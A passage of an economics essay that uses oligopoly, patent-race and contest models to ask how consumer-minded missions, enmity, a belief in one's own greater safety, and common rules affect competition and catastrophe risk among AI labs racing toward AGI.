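| Firm 1: 0.2 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| Firm 1: 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Firm 1: 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Firm 1: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both: 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.231 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

At a weight of 0.2, firm 1 earns a seventh less on each unit but sells 29 percent more units, so its profit rises from 0.111 to 0.122. Its rival loses more than a quarter of its profit. Consumer surplus rises from 0.222 to 0.255.

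Firm 1's profit peaks at a weight of 1/3. Hamada, in *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms* (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility), points out that a consumer-minded firm facing a profit-maximizer can get the same result as a firm that sets its output first and leaves its rival to adjust. Beyond the peak, a higher weight lowers firm 1's profit, but it still earns more than an ordinary firm would until the weight reaches 0.6. At a weight of 1, it produces so much that the price falls to cost, the rival leaves the market, and firm 1 earns nothing. Full welfare maximization would lead to the same outcome here.

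If both firms adopt a weight of 0.2, each earns 0.089, less than the 0.111 each would earn if neither did. But neither would go back to pure profit-seeking on its own, because its profit would fall further, to 0.082. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and buyers benefit from it.

### Owners who want only profit

Firm 1's owners can get the same effect without caring about consumers themselves, by putting someone who does in charge of output. Economists call this strategic delegation, where owners hand decisions to a manager whose goals differ from their own in order to influence rivals.

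Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, argued that when firms' choices affect one another, those that aim for maximum profit don't necessarily earn it. In his example, a monopolist faces a possible newcomer. Once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, and the newcomer can work this out in advance. A manager known to prefer fighting could therefore keep the newcomer out and earn the owners more.

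Two papers from 1987 extended the idea to contracts between owners and managers. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, concluded that owners will generally distort a manager's incentives when the manager competes with rival firms' managers, but less when the owners are unsure what their costs will be. In markets where firms choose quantities, owners want a manager who cares about sales as well as profit. Sklivas (1987) found that this brings such a market closer to perfect competition.

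GlaxoSmithKline tried something similar in 2012, when it set up a unit for the least developed countries and tied staff incentives there to sales volume instead of profit. The company hoped to gain market share, and its drugs became much cheaper in those countries. Other drug companies then copied the strategy and competition became fierce, according to *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2017). This looks more like the table's last row than its second row.

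A concern for customers could also spread without anybody planning it. In *Why firms should care for customers*, Königstein and Müller (2001) used an evolutionary model in which firms act on their preferences and the more profitable preferences become more common. They showed that caring about one's own customers as well as profit can be an advantage. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm found that caring about all consumers, including the rival's, works even better as a commitment to high output. A firm that profits from its mission may therefore be sincere about it.

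*Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives* (Kopel and Brand, 2012) models a socially concerned firm and a profit-maximizer that each decide whether to hire a manager to choose its output. Both hire one. If their costs are similar, the socially concerned firm still has the larger market share and the higher profit, as *Corporate social responsibility, profits and welfare with managerial firms* (Fanti and Buccella, 2017) summarizes the result. Its profit rises and then falls as it puts more weight on consumers, much as in the table.

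### How much weight would they choose?

Planer-Friedrich and Sahm worked out what weight profit-seeking owners would choose in the market described above. The best choice is 1/3 against a firm that can't choose a weight in response. If both firms can choose, each chooses about 0.22 and earns 0.086. The strategy becomes less attractive with more competitors, and by their formula the weight falls to 0.20 with three firms and 0.09 with ten.

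A firm with lower costs puts more weight on consumers. If its rival's unit cost is higher by a third of the gap between the cheaper firm's cost and the most any buyer would pay, the cheaper firm chooses a weight of 1/2 and the rival chooses zero. The price then falls to the rival's cost and the rival sells nothing, though it would have stayed in business against a firm that only maximized profit. Strong firms may therefore look more socially minded than weak ones simply because they gain more from putting weight on consumers.

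The same commitment can keep newcomers out. Suppose entering the market costs 0.04, about a sixth of a monopolist's profit of 0.25. An ordinary monopolist would lose its position, because a newcomer could expect to earn much more than 0.04. But a monopolist that commits to a weight of 0.51 makes entry unprofitable and keeps a profit of 0.22. Consumers do about as well as they would with two ordinary firms. If nobody threatens to enter, the commitment doesn't help the monopolist.

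*Static and Dynamic Approaches to Corporate Social Responsibility as a Strategic Tool*, by Andaluz and Jarne, models two firms whose owners can pay managers for profit alone, for profit and revenue, or for profit and consumer surplus. Both sets of owners choose profit and consumer surplus, though a bonus for sales might seem simpler. Competition is milder than when both managers get a bonus for sales, and each firm earns 0.086 instead of 0.080.

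The contest is milder because of how the firms react to each other. When its rival makes one more unit, an ordinary firm cuts its own output by half a unit. A firm that puts a weight of 0.2 on consumers cuts by only 0.44 units, because it minds the falling price less. Its rival therefore has less to gain from an aggressive manager.

A mission to help consumers can leave them worse off when profit-seeking owners also set sales bonuses. In Fanti and Buccella's model, the weight on consumers comes from outside and is the same for both firms, perhaps because the same stakeholders press both. Without sales bonuses, a higher weight lowers profits, and both firms make losses once it exceeds 1/2. But if owners can set bonuses, they cut the bonuses by more than enough to offset the mission's effect on output. Raising the weight from zero to 0.2 then increases each firm's profit from 0.080 to 0.085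 and reduces total output from 0.800 to 0.783, which hurts consumers. Rivals would therefore need to know a firm's pay scheme as well as its mission to predict how hard it will compete.

### A firm that also counts its pollution

Concern about harm has the opposite effect. *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2015) models a polluting industry in which a few firms compete by choosing how much to produce (a Cournot oligopoly). One firm cares about consumer surplus and its own share of the pollution, while its rivals care only about profit. Its concern for consumers makes it produce more, and its concern about pollution makes it produce less. If the market is large enough, the concern for consumers outweighs the concern about pollution, and the firm produces and earns more than its rivals. Welfare is also higher,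 and the results still hold when the government adds a socially optimal tax on pollution.

The two-firm market can illustrate why size matters, with a simple kind of pollution added. Suppose firm 1 counts a harm of h for every unit it makes. An extra unit also lowers the price a little for everybody who buys, so the benefit to consumers grows with the number of units already on sale, while the harm from the extra unit stays the same. Firm 1 makes more than its rival if

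θ × total output > h.

If price minus cost equals a minus total output, where a measures the size of the market, the condition becomes a > 3h/(2θ).

If firm 1 puts a weight of 0.2 on consumers and the harm is 0.1 per unit, it earns more than its rival only when the market is larger than 0.75. The original market has a size of 1, so firm 1 earns 0.115 there and its rival earns 0.103. If the harm is 0.2 per unit, the market has to be larger than 1.5, so in the original market firm 1 earns 0.102 and its rival earns 0.128.

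Caring about pollution does not guarantee less of it. In the first case, the two firms together make 0.679 units, slightly more than the 0.667 two profit-maximizers would make, so total pollution goes up if both firms are equally dirty. In the second case, total output falls to 0.643, but the rival raises its output by half as much as firm 1 cuts its own.

### Rivals have to see the commitment

Firm 1 earns the extra profit only because its rival cuts output. If firm 1 had a weight of 0.2 but firm 2 believed it was only maximizing profit, firm 2 would still make 0.333 units. Firm 1 would then make 0.407 units and earn 0.106, less than if it had never cared about consumers.

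The rival must also believe that firm 1 will stick to its announced goal. Once firm 2 has cut back to 0.286 units, firm 1's owners could earn 0.128 by secretly telling their manager to maximize profit, compared with 0.122 if they stick to the mission. A rival that expects this has no reason to cut back. Albuquerque and Cabral (2022), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, see secret renegotiation as a weakness of the older delegation models. They think a mission is easier to believe when it rests on the known preferences of investors, or on directors and chief executives with a reputation to protect.

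They concede that many skeptics dismiss mission statements as empty talk, but think the statements are too prominent to be meaningless. The pay data they cite offer only weak support for this view. More than half of the companies in the S&P index use environmental, social or governance measures to set executive pay, but in that sample these measures typically determine only about 1 to 12.5 percent of it.

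There is also little evidence that owners choose pay to influence their rivals. In *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin tested a model in which owners reward or penalize managers for sales, and the results did not confirm the model's predictions. Most of the firms rewarded managers for profit, and the effect of sales on pay varied widely. A few firms may still use a mission to influence their rivals, but these results are a reason not to assume that they do.

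### When firms compete on price

Outputs in the two-firm market are strategic substitutes, so the rival produces less when the other firm commits to producing more. Prices tend to be strategic complements, so if a firm commits to a low price, its rival will probably lower its price too.

Suppose two firms have no costs and sell somewhat different products. Each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If both maximize profit, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444. If firm 1 commits to a price of 0.60, its rival does best by charging 0.65, and firm 1's profit falls to 0.435. If firm 1 commits to 0.70, the rival raises its price to 0.675 and firm 1 earns 0.446. Profit-seeking owners would therefore prefer a manager who likes high prices to one who cares about consumers.

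Planer-Friedrich and Sahm showed that owners in this kind of market put no weight on consumers unless buyers will pay extra for a responsible firm's product. Sklivas likewise found that delegation brings price competition closer to collusion. A firm that truly cares about consumers could still charge less, but it would give up some profit to do so.

Rivals may also follow for reasons unrelated to price. In one of Albuquerque and Cabral's examples, a clean technology becomes cheaper for everybody when more firms adopt it. Two firms that looked only at profit would each keep the old technology, even though both would earn more if both switched. A firm that publicly commits to a mission of clean production can give its rival a reason to do the same, and both then earn more.

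### A lab that wants wide access

OpenAI's goal of putting AI in the hands of as many people as possible comes closer than other AI labs' aims to valuing consumers' welfare as well as profit. A lab with this goal would serve more users and charge them less than a lab that only maximized profit. If other labs believed it would keep expanding, they might expect less demand for their own products and build less. The lab could then gain market share and profit, so cheap access is weak evidence that its mission is sincere.

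Whether rivals would retreat is much less certain. AI labs post prices, which suggests they compete on price, but they can't sell more than their computing capacity allows, so when capacity is short they compete largely on quantity. A data center that a lab has already paid for also shows commitment more convincingly than a mission statement does, but a lab that wanted only profit could build the same data center for the same reason. And a rival that expected today's scale to decide who leads later might build more in response, which can't happen in the two-firm market because it has only one period.

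These models describe output, so applying them to research races takes a further step. Suppose the two firms in the original market race for a discovery that would lower the winner's unit cost by 0.1, and the loser can't copy it. If both want only profit, a firm earns 0.160 if it wins and 0.090 if it loses, a difference of 0.070. If firm 1 puts a weight of 0.2 on consumers, the difference rises to 0.075 for firm 1 and falls to 0.060 for its rival.

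Consumers do equally well whichever firm wins, so the weight adds nothing to the gap directly. Firm 1 has more to gain because it makes more units, like the public firm in Basak and Wang's model, while its rival makes fewer and has less to gain. If both firms adopt the weight, both gaps narrow to 0.065, because tougher competition reduces the winner's profit. On these numbers, a mission of wide access gives a lab slightly more reason to race but weakens its rival's incentive by more. The effect on the overall pace of the race would depend on how each lab's research responds to its incentives and on how much of the computing power bought for users goes into training the next model.

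The pollution example's treatment of harm is harder to apply to AI. In that example, each unit does the same damage, so a large enough market always favours producing more. Some harm from AI, such as the errors and scams that come with everyday use, may work the same way. But the likelihood of a catastrophe may depend on what the most capable system can do and hardly at all on how many people use it. If the damage from each use also grows with capability, a larger market may not outweigh it, and a lab that cared about both users and harm could have good reason to sell less than its rivals.

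## Does fear of a careless winner speed up a careful lab?

A safety-motivated lab that expects its rival to be careless has an extra reason to win, because it thinks it could prevent harm by coming first. Economists had studied competitors like this in auctions where the losing bidders care who gets the object, before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### Paying to keep a rival from winning

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared that other countries would buy them, so both paid Ukraine to give them up (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, 1996). In 1994 alone, the United States gave Ukraine $350 million towards dismantling its nuclear weapons and another $350 million in economic aid.

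In their model of such a sale, each buyer suffers a loss if someone else gets the object, and the size of the loss depends on who gets it. Economists call this an identity-dependent externality. A buyer will pay up to what the object is worth to it plus its "worst fear", the loss it would suffer if the most threatening rival got the object. A buyer that values the object at 5 and has a worst fear of 8 will therefore pay up to 13. If the fears are large enough, the seller earns most by keeping the object and charging all the buyers for not selling it, much as Ukraine did.

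A technology race has no seller who can take the competitors' money and keep the technology from all of them. Unless the competitors can agree that nobody will have it, they can act on their fears only by trying harder to win.

In *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, Klose and Kovenock (2012) studied contests in which the losers pay too. In one of their examples, a moderate and two extremists each value their own victory at 1. The moderate values a victory by either extremist at 0.5, and each extremist values a victory by the moderate at 0.5 but a victory by the other extremist at only 0.25. Each extremist therefore gains 0.75 by winning instead of the other extremist, while the moderate gains 0.5 by winning instead of either of them.

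If the biggest spender always wins, the moderate spends nothing and the extremists together spend 0.75 on average. Adding more moderates doesn't change this, even though a moderate's victory would be best for the group. If luck also matters, and a contestant's chance of winning is its share of total spending, the moderate spends half as much as each extremist and wins a fifth of the time. Total spending falls to 0.40.

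Loury's patent race uses the second rule, which is probably closer to AI research, where luck plays a large part. Under either rule, the contestants who most fear each other's victory spend the most, and the contestant whose victory the others mind least is the least likely to win.

### Enmity between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) builds a similar preference into a model of an AI race. Each team draws its capability at random, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it comes first. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

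A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anybody causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At 0.4, a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, as Bova, Müller and Harack explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

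Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes more likely to win, which is worth more to it the greater its enmity. But it also adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, and capability spread evenly between 0 and μ, the gain and the loss balance when safety is

μ / (e × n),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. Any less safety than that would be unnecessary, because the second team already finds it too dangerous to cut its own safety enough to overtake. For two teams and a μ of 0.5, the probabilities of disaster are as follows.

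| Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in both cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues also suggest that teams pledge to give away part of their winnings. If every team pledged half the prize to causes they all valued as highly as winning it themselves, their effective enmity would halve.

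Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed a similar attitude. It also cites a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. An enmity far below 1 would be enough for that. At 0.2, a team would accept up to a 20 percent risk of disaster to win, even if its rival would otherwise be certain to succeed safely.

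A safety-motivated lab may fear that a rival will cause a disaster without feeling enmity, which is aversion to the rival's success. If one team in the two-team example with unknown capabilities has an enmity of 1 and the other has an enmity of zero, the second team wants only to avoid a disaster and doesn't care who prevents it. In equilibrium, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 rather than full safety, and its rival chooses 0.58. At full safety it would beat that rival only about 1 percent of the time, so its care would hardly ever matter, while at 0.75 it wins 22 percent of the time.

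Fear of a careless winner has made the careful team less careful, and the risk of disaster is 38 percent. If the careful team could commit to full safety before its rival chose, the rival would have less need to cut corners and would raise its own safety to 0.77. The risk would then fall to 19 percent.

A pledge to share the prize would do little for this team, because it would reduce what the loser misses out on if a rival wins but would not change the difference in safety between the two teams.

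### How a catastrophe cancels out

Tan looks at a later moment, when either of two players could deploy AGI and has to decide whether to go first. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the first player wins a prize V, while the second gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

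second: −(1 − π)D.

Both players bear the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so the payoff from going first exceeds the payoff from going second by πV − I, where π is the chance of safe deployment, V is the prize and I is the investment cost. With an investment cost of 40 and a 0.8 chance of safe deployment, going first is better once the prize exceeds 50, however large the catastrophe would be.

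Going first can be a lab's better choice even when it expects to lose by it. If the prize is 60 and a catastrophe would cost 200, the first lab to deploy expects to lose 32 and the second expects to lose 40. Both would be better off if neither deployed. A lab without a rival would wait until the prize reached 100, and Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

Now suppose a lab believes that its own chance of deploying safely is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.7. By going first, it thinks it can lower the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent. This adds a saviour premium of

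D × (π_self − π_rival) = 200 × 0.1 = 20

to the value of going first. The lab now prefers to go first if 0.8V − 40 + 20 is positive, so the prize it needs falls from 50 to 25.

| Cost of catastrophe | Prize needed with no rival | Prize needed against an equally safe rival | Prize needed if the lab thinks itself safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
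| 400 | 150 | 50 | 0 |

A larger catastrophe would make a lone lab more patient. It would make no difference to a lab that considers its rival equally safe, and it would make a lab that considers itself safer less patient. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 400, that lab would rather deploy first, even for no prize, than let its rival deploy.

Tan concludes that the players most worried about catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race, provided they think their rivals are less safe. By the same logic, a "warning shot", an accident that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, could speed up the race. That seems right if the accident changes only how bad the labs expect a catastrophe to be. But an accident in a lab's own systems might also make that lab doubt that it is safer than its rivals, which would weaken its incentive to race.

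### Who is the safer lab?

Tan names three people who justify racing by their own superior safety, Amodei, Altman and Musk, but the examples fit that description only loosely. Altman's argument that democracies must beat authoritarians is more about enmity than carelessness. Amodei argues that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, which might require keeping up with rivals but not deploying first. Still, if each of the three thinks his own lab is the safest, at most one of them can be right.

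The result depends heavily on whether the labs agree about how safe each of them is. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe means a loss of 200, suppose both labs accept that one has a 0.8 chance of deploying safely and the other 0.7. The less safe lab now has a negative premium. It would rather let its rival go first until the prize reaches about 86, because deploying sooner would expose it to more danger from its own system than from its rival's. The safer lab knows this, so it doesn't need to deploy when the prize is 25. It can let the prize grow, and its safest course is to deploy just before the prize reaches 86.

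Two equally safe labs would have deployed at 50, so a difference in safety that both labs agree on delays deployment. It also lets the safer lab go first. If each lab believes that it has the 0.8 and its rival the 0.7, both prefer to go first from 25 onwards, and each has good reason to expect the other to move. So in Tan's model the premium speeds up the race mainly when the labs disagree about who is safer. A single lab with a premium can wait if it knows that its rival is in no rush, though real labs rarely know that much about each other.

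The careful lab can also be right that a careless rival is about to deploy. If so, deploying first lowers the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which benefits the rival as much as the lab. Advising the lab to hold back would then be a mistake. But the lab is choosing the better of two bad outcomes. A planner who counted both players' losses would not let even the safer lab deploy until the prize reached 150.

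### What if the rival isn't ready?

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys. Tan accepts that the result changes if reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far from being able to deploy. A lab can then weigh the danger as if it had no rival.

Most real cases would fall between those two extremes. Suppose the prize is 80, a lab could deploy now with a 0.8 chance of safety, and another year of research would raise that chance to 0.9. Ignoring interest, deploying now is worth −16 to the lab and deploying in a year is worth 12, but if the lab waits, the rival may deploy first.

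If the rival is as safe as the lab is today, the lab should wait as long as the chance of losing its place during the year is below 54 percent. If the rival's chance of safety is only 0.7, the limit falls to 39 percent. The saviour motive still makes the lab less patient, but the catastrophe no longer cancels out. Doubling its cost to 400 raises the limits to 67 and 43 percent, so greater danger now makes both kinds of lab more willing to wait. (In a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which firms can keep responding to each other's pace, a high enough shared risk rules out perpetual racing altogether.)

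A lab's own behavior can also affect the chance that its rival deploys. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this point about states, chiefly the United States and China, in *Against racing to AGI*. They grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that a state can influence its opponent through cooperation and deterrence. Labs have fewer means of deterrence than states. But a lab that speeds up because it fears a rival gives that rival a reason to speed up too, and may then take the rival's response as proof that it was right to hurry.

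Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. The saviour premium, however, depends on the first deployment preventing the second. If the careless rival in Tan's example deployed later anyway, with its 30 percent risk unchanged, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from either system would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. That is lower than the 70 percent chance if the careful lab had stayed out.

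On these numbers, going first lowers the total risk only if the rival has less than about a 42 percent chance of still deploying. That threshold would be higher if the first system helped defend against the second, or if the rival used the extra time to become safer. It would be lower if the careful lab had to cut its own safety to go first, as the team without enmity did in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

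### The unilateralist's curse

Tan describes the saviour premium as a case of the unilateralist's curse. The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which is about situations where several people can each take an action that affects everybody. In one of its examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one decides that the benefits are greater and releases the particles, which cools the planet.

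Every agent in their model wants what is best for all and has unbiased judgment. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1, a single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

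This fits AI labs that disagree about how dangerous a system is. If several labs could release an equally capable system and all but one judged it too risky, the public would still get it. Good intentions would not prevent this, since all the agents in the theoretical model have them.

The curse applies less well to the saviour premium. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action's value doesn't depend on who takes it, but the premium exists only because the lab believes that it does. The agents in their model also act because they believe the action is good, whereas a lab in Tan's suicide region can be quite sure that deploying is bad and still deploy because it expects its rival's deployment to be worse. Correcting the lab's estimate of the danger wouldn't necessarily stop it, and if the lab had underestimated how bad a catastrophe would be, the correction would make it hurry more.

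But a lab can make a similar error in estimating its own safety. Suppose two labs are equally safe, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of believing it is the safer one. The probability that at least one believes this is 75 percent, and the probability that both do is 25 percent. In Tan's model, deployment comes earlier when both believe it. If pride raises each lab's chance of overrating itself to 80 percent, the probability that both do so is 64 percent.

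Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies that labs could adapt: agents can pool their evidence, let a majority decide, or each ask what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the most optimistic in the group. In one version of their model, four agents who can't communicate do best if each acts only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A lab could similarly require a wide margin before acting on the belief that it is safer than its rivals, or let outsiders compare their safety work. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many mavericks in history were right to ignore their peers. A lab that really is safer would lose something by doubting itself, but it would lose less if it could show rivals its evidence, since a rival that accepted the evidence would have its own reason to wait.

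## When does one lab's caution make its rivals slow down?

A careful lab can slow a rival by convincing it that waiting is safer. It might also slow a rival just by slowing down itself, if the rival's best response is to slow down too. In the race with one attempt, the rival sped up instead, which cancelled most of the careful lab's restraint. But two economic models from 2026 describe AI races in which caution can spread from one firm to another, even though every firm wants only profit.

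### Speed or safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe. As more firms join, each shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

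An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms choose what share of their resources to spend on speed, x for one and y for the other. A firm that spends 10 percent on speed discovers AGI at a rate of 0.1 a year, and has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it gets there first. A safe winner earns 1, a disaster costs each firm 2, and the interest rate is 5 percent. To the firm that chooses x, the race is worth

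U = (x(1 − 3x) − 2y²) / (0.05 + x + y).

The firm does best with x = (1 − U)/6, so it hurries less when the race is worth more to it. The same is true in Doraszelski's patent-race model, where a firm in a valuable position has less to gain from ending the race quickly.

| Race | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Average wait | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 14.8% each | 14.8% | 3.4 years | 0.11 |
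| Two firms, one committed to 10% | 10% and 13.1% | 11.8% | 4.3 years | 0.13 and 0.21 |
| Two firms under a common rule | 5% each | 5% | 10 years | 0.25 |
| Three firms | 18.0% each | 18.0% | 1.9 years | −0.08 |
| Three firms under a common rule | 3.5% each | 3.5% | 9.6 years | 0.17 |

If one of two firms commits to spending only 10 percent on speed, its rival has more time and less to fear from losing. The rival's place in the race becomes more valuable, so it cuts its spending on speed from 14.8 to 13.1 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a credible commitment to caution can make competitors slow down and leave everyone better off.

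The committed firm gains only because its rival responds. If the rival had stayed at 14.8 percent, the commitment would have lowered the committed firm's value from 0.11 to 0.09. The rival also gains more than the committed firm, so each firm would rather have the other commit.

With three firms, each expects to lose 0.08 by racing, so all would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out would lose about 0.25, because the other two would carry on and might cause a disaster. A common rule would turn each firm's 0.08 loss into a gain of 0.17. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may therefore call for industry-wide rules without being public-minded.

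In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on whether firms expect to gain from the race. It lowers the risk when the number of firms is below the critical market size, where they do expect to gain, and raises it above that size. In the example, doubling every firm's resources lowers the risk slightly with two firms, from 14.8 to 14.6 percent, because the faster race makes a firm's place in it more valuable. With three firms, doubling resources raises the risk slightly, from 18.0 to 18.1 percent, because it brings an expected loss closer and a firm can escape that loss only by winning.

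One firm's caution is a poor substitute for a common rule. In the two-firm race, the commitment achieves less than a third of the rule's reduction in risk. Gan reaches a similar conclusion in a model of three labs, where a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 points (100 points would mean a 63 percent chance of catastrophe). Under a common rule, a reduction of a quarter of a point would be enough to justify the month. If one lab slowed to the pace set by the common rule, Gan's formulas imply that the other two would still require a reduction of about 7.5 points, because they would still be racing each other.

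### A cautious public lab

A government could make the commitment itself by funding a lab that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can improve welfare in some environments, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. In the two-firm example, the result depends on whether the public lab replaces a private firm or joins as a third competitor.

If a public lab that spends 5 percent on speed replaces one of the two private firms, the other firm cuts the share it spends on speed from 14.8 to 11.2 percent. The risk of disaster falls to 9.3 percent, and the average wait for AGI grows to more than six years. If the public lab joins the race instead, both private firms raise their shares from 14.8 to 15.4 percent because they have one more rival to beat. The overall risk still falls a little, to 14.0 percent, because the public lab sometimes wins. But AGI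 arrives about seven months sooner, which is no improvement if society would rather not have AGI at that level of risk. A public lab that spent 10 percent on speed wouldn't lower the risk at all by joining.

Private firms slow down for a newcomer only if losing to it would be better for them than the race they are already in. With two private firms, the race is worth 0.11 to each, and losing to the public lab is worth nothing at best. A promise to share the lab's AGI would make them slow down only if it gave each firm more than about 22 percent of the prize's value. With four private firms, each would expect to lose 0.18 by racing among themselves but only 0.10 if the public lab won, so they would slow down without such a promise, though only from 19.7 to 19.6 percent. Public entry therefore slows private firms most effectively when their race is already bad for all of them, or when the public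 lab gives its results away.

### Racing and pacing

Firms in the example choose their speed once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

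Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose that racing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the interest rate is 25 percent. For simplicity, assume the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two equal firms that start on the threshold can both race forever or both pace, which means staying exactly on it. The values below are in years of current profit.

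| Disaster rate above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 5.9 | 5.0 | Racing |
| 7.5% a year | 4.4 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% a year | 3.3 | 5.0 | Pacing |

The boundaries between the three regions are at 5 and 10 percent. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up 10 points of profit growth from its own progress but avoids 5 points of losses to its rival, a net cost of 5 points a year. Avoiding a danger below 5 percent isn't worth that, so they race. If only one firm slows down, it gives up the full 10 points. Avoiding a danger above 10 percent is worth that, so a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did. In general, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth in profit from a firm's own racing, β is the loss from its rival's, and g is the pace of safety relative to full speed.

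Between 5 and 10 percent, there are two equilibria: both firms race, or both pace. Each firm would rather they both paced, but neither gains from slowing down if it expects the other to race. The width of this range equals the part of a firm's gain that comes at its rival's expense, which is also what causes the common-pool problem in patent races.

Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader that starts on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. The leader slows to the pace of safety and lets the rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its expected payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start.

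A leader may pause because it has the most control over the danger and would lose its own profits in a disaster. In some cases it does best by racing a little further first, so that its lead lasts longer, and then pausing while its rival and safety catch up. If safety is already far behind, a pause would mean a long wait in danger, so the leader races forever.

Caution by the firm that is behind doesn't have the same effect. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower's restraint makes nobody safer. Fudenberg and Koh note that this restraint also makes the leader less willing to stop and wait. Under pacing, the follower races until it catches up with the leader.

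The firms can also sustain pacing through the threat that if either one races, both will race forever after. For dangers up to the upper boundary, this threat works if and only if each firm values permanent pacing at least as much as permanent racing. Patience helps sustain pacing if danger grows with distance from the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of a race.

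Faster progress in safety also favors pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it raises the safe speed and firms give up less by holding back. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 percent, and firms facing a danger of 7.5 percent would no longer race. A safety-motivated lab might therefore slow its rivals by doing safety research and sharing it. In Gan's model, however, more safety research made the labs race harder.

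### What a concern for society adds

Fudenberg and Koh remark that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. A firm that counted outside losses worth a third of its own would treat a 7.5 percent danger like a 10 percent one. The three regions suggest that if it counted any more than that, it would slow down when in the lead, whatever its rival did. Society's losses from an AI catastrophe would be far larger than a third of one company's value, so a lab wouldn't have to give them much weight.

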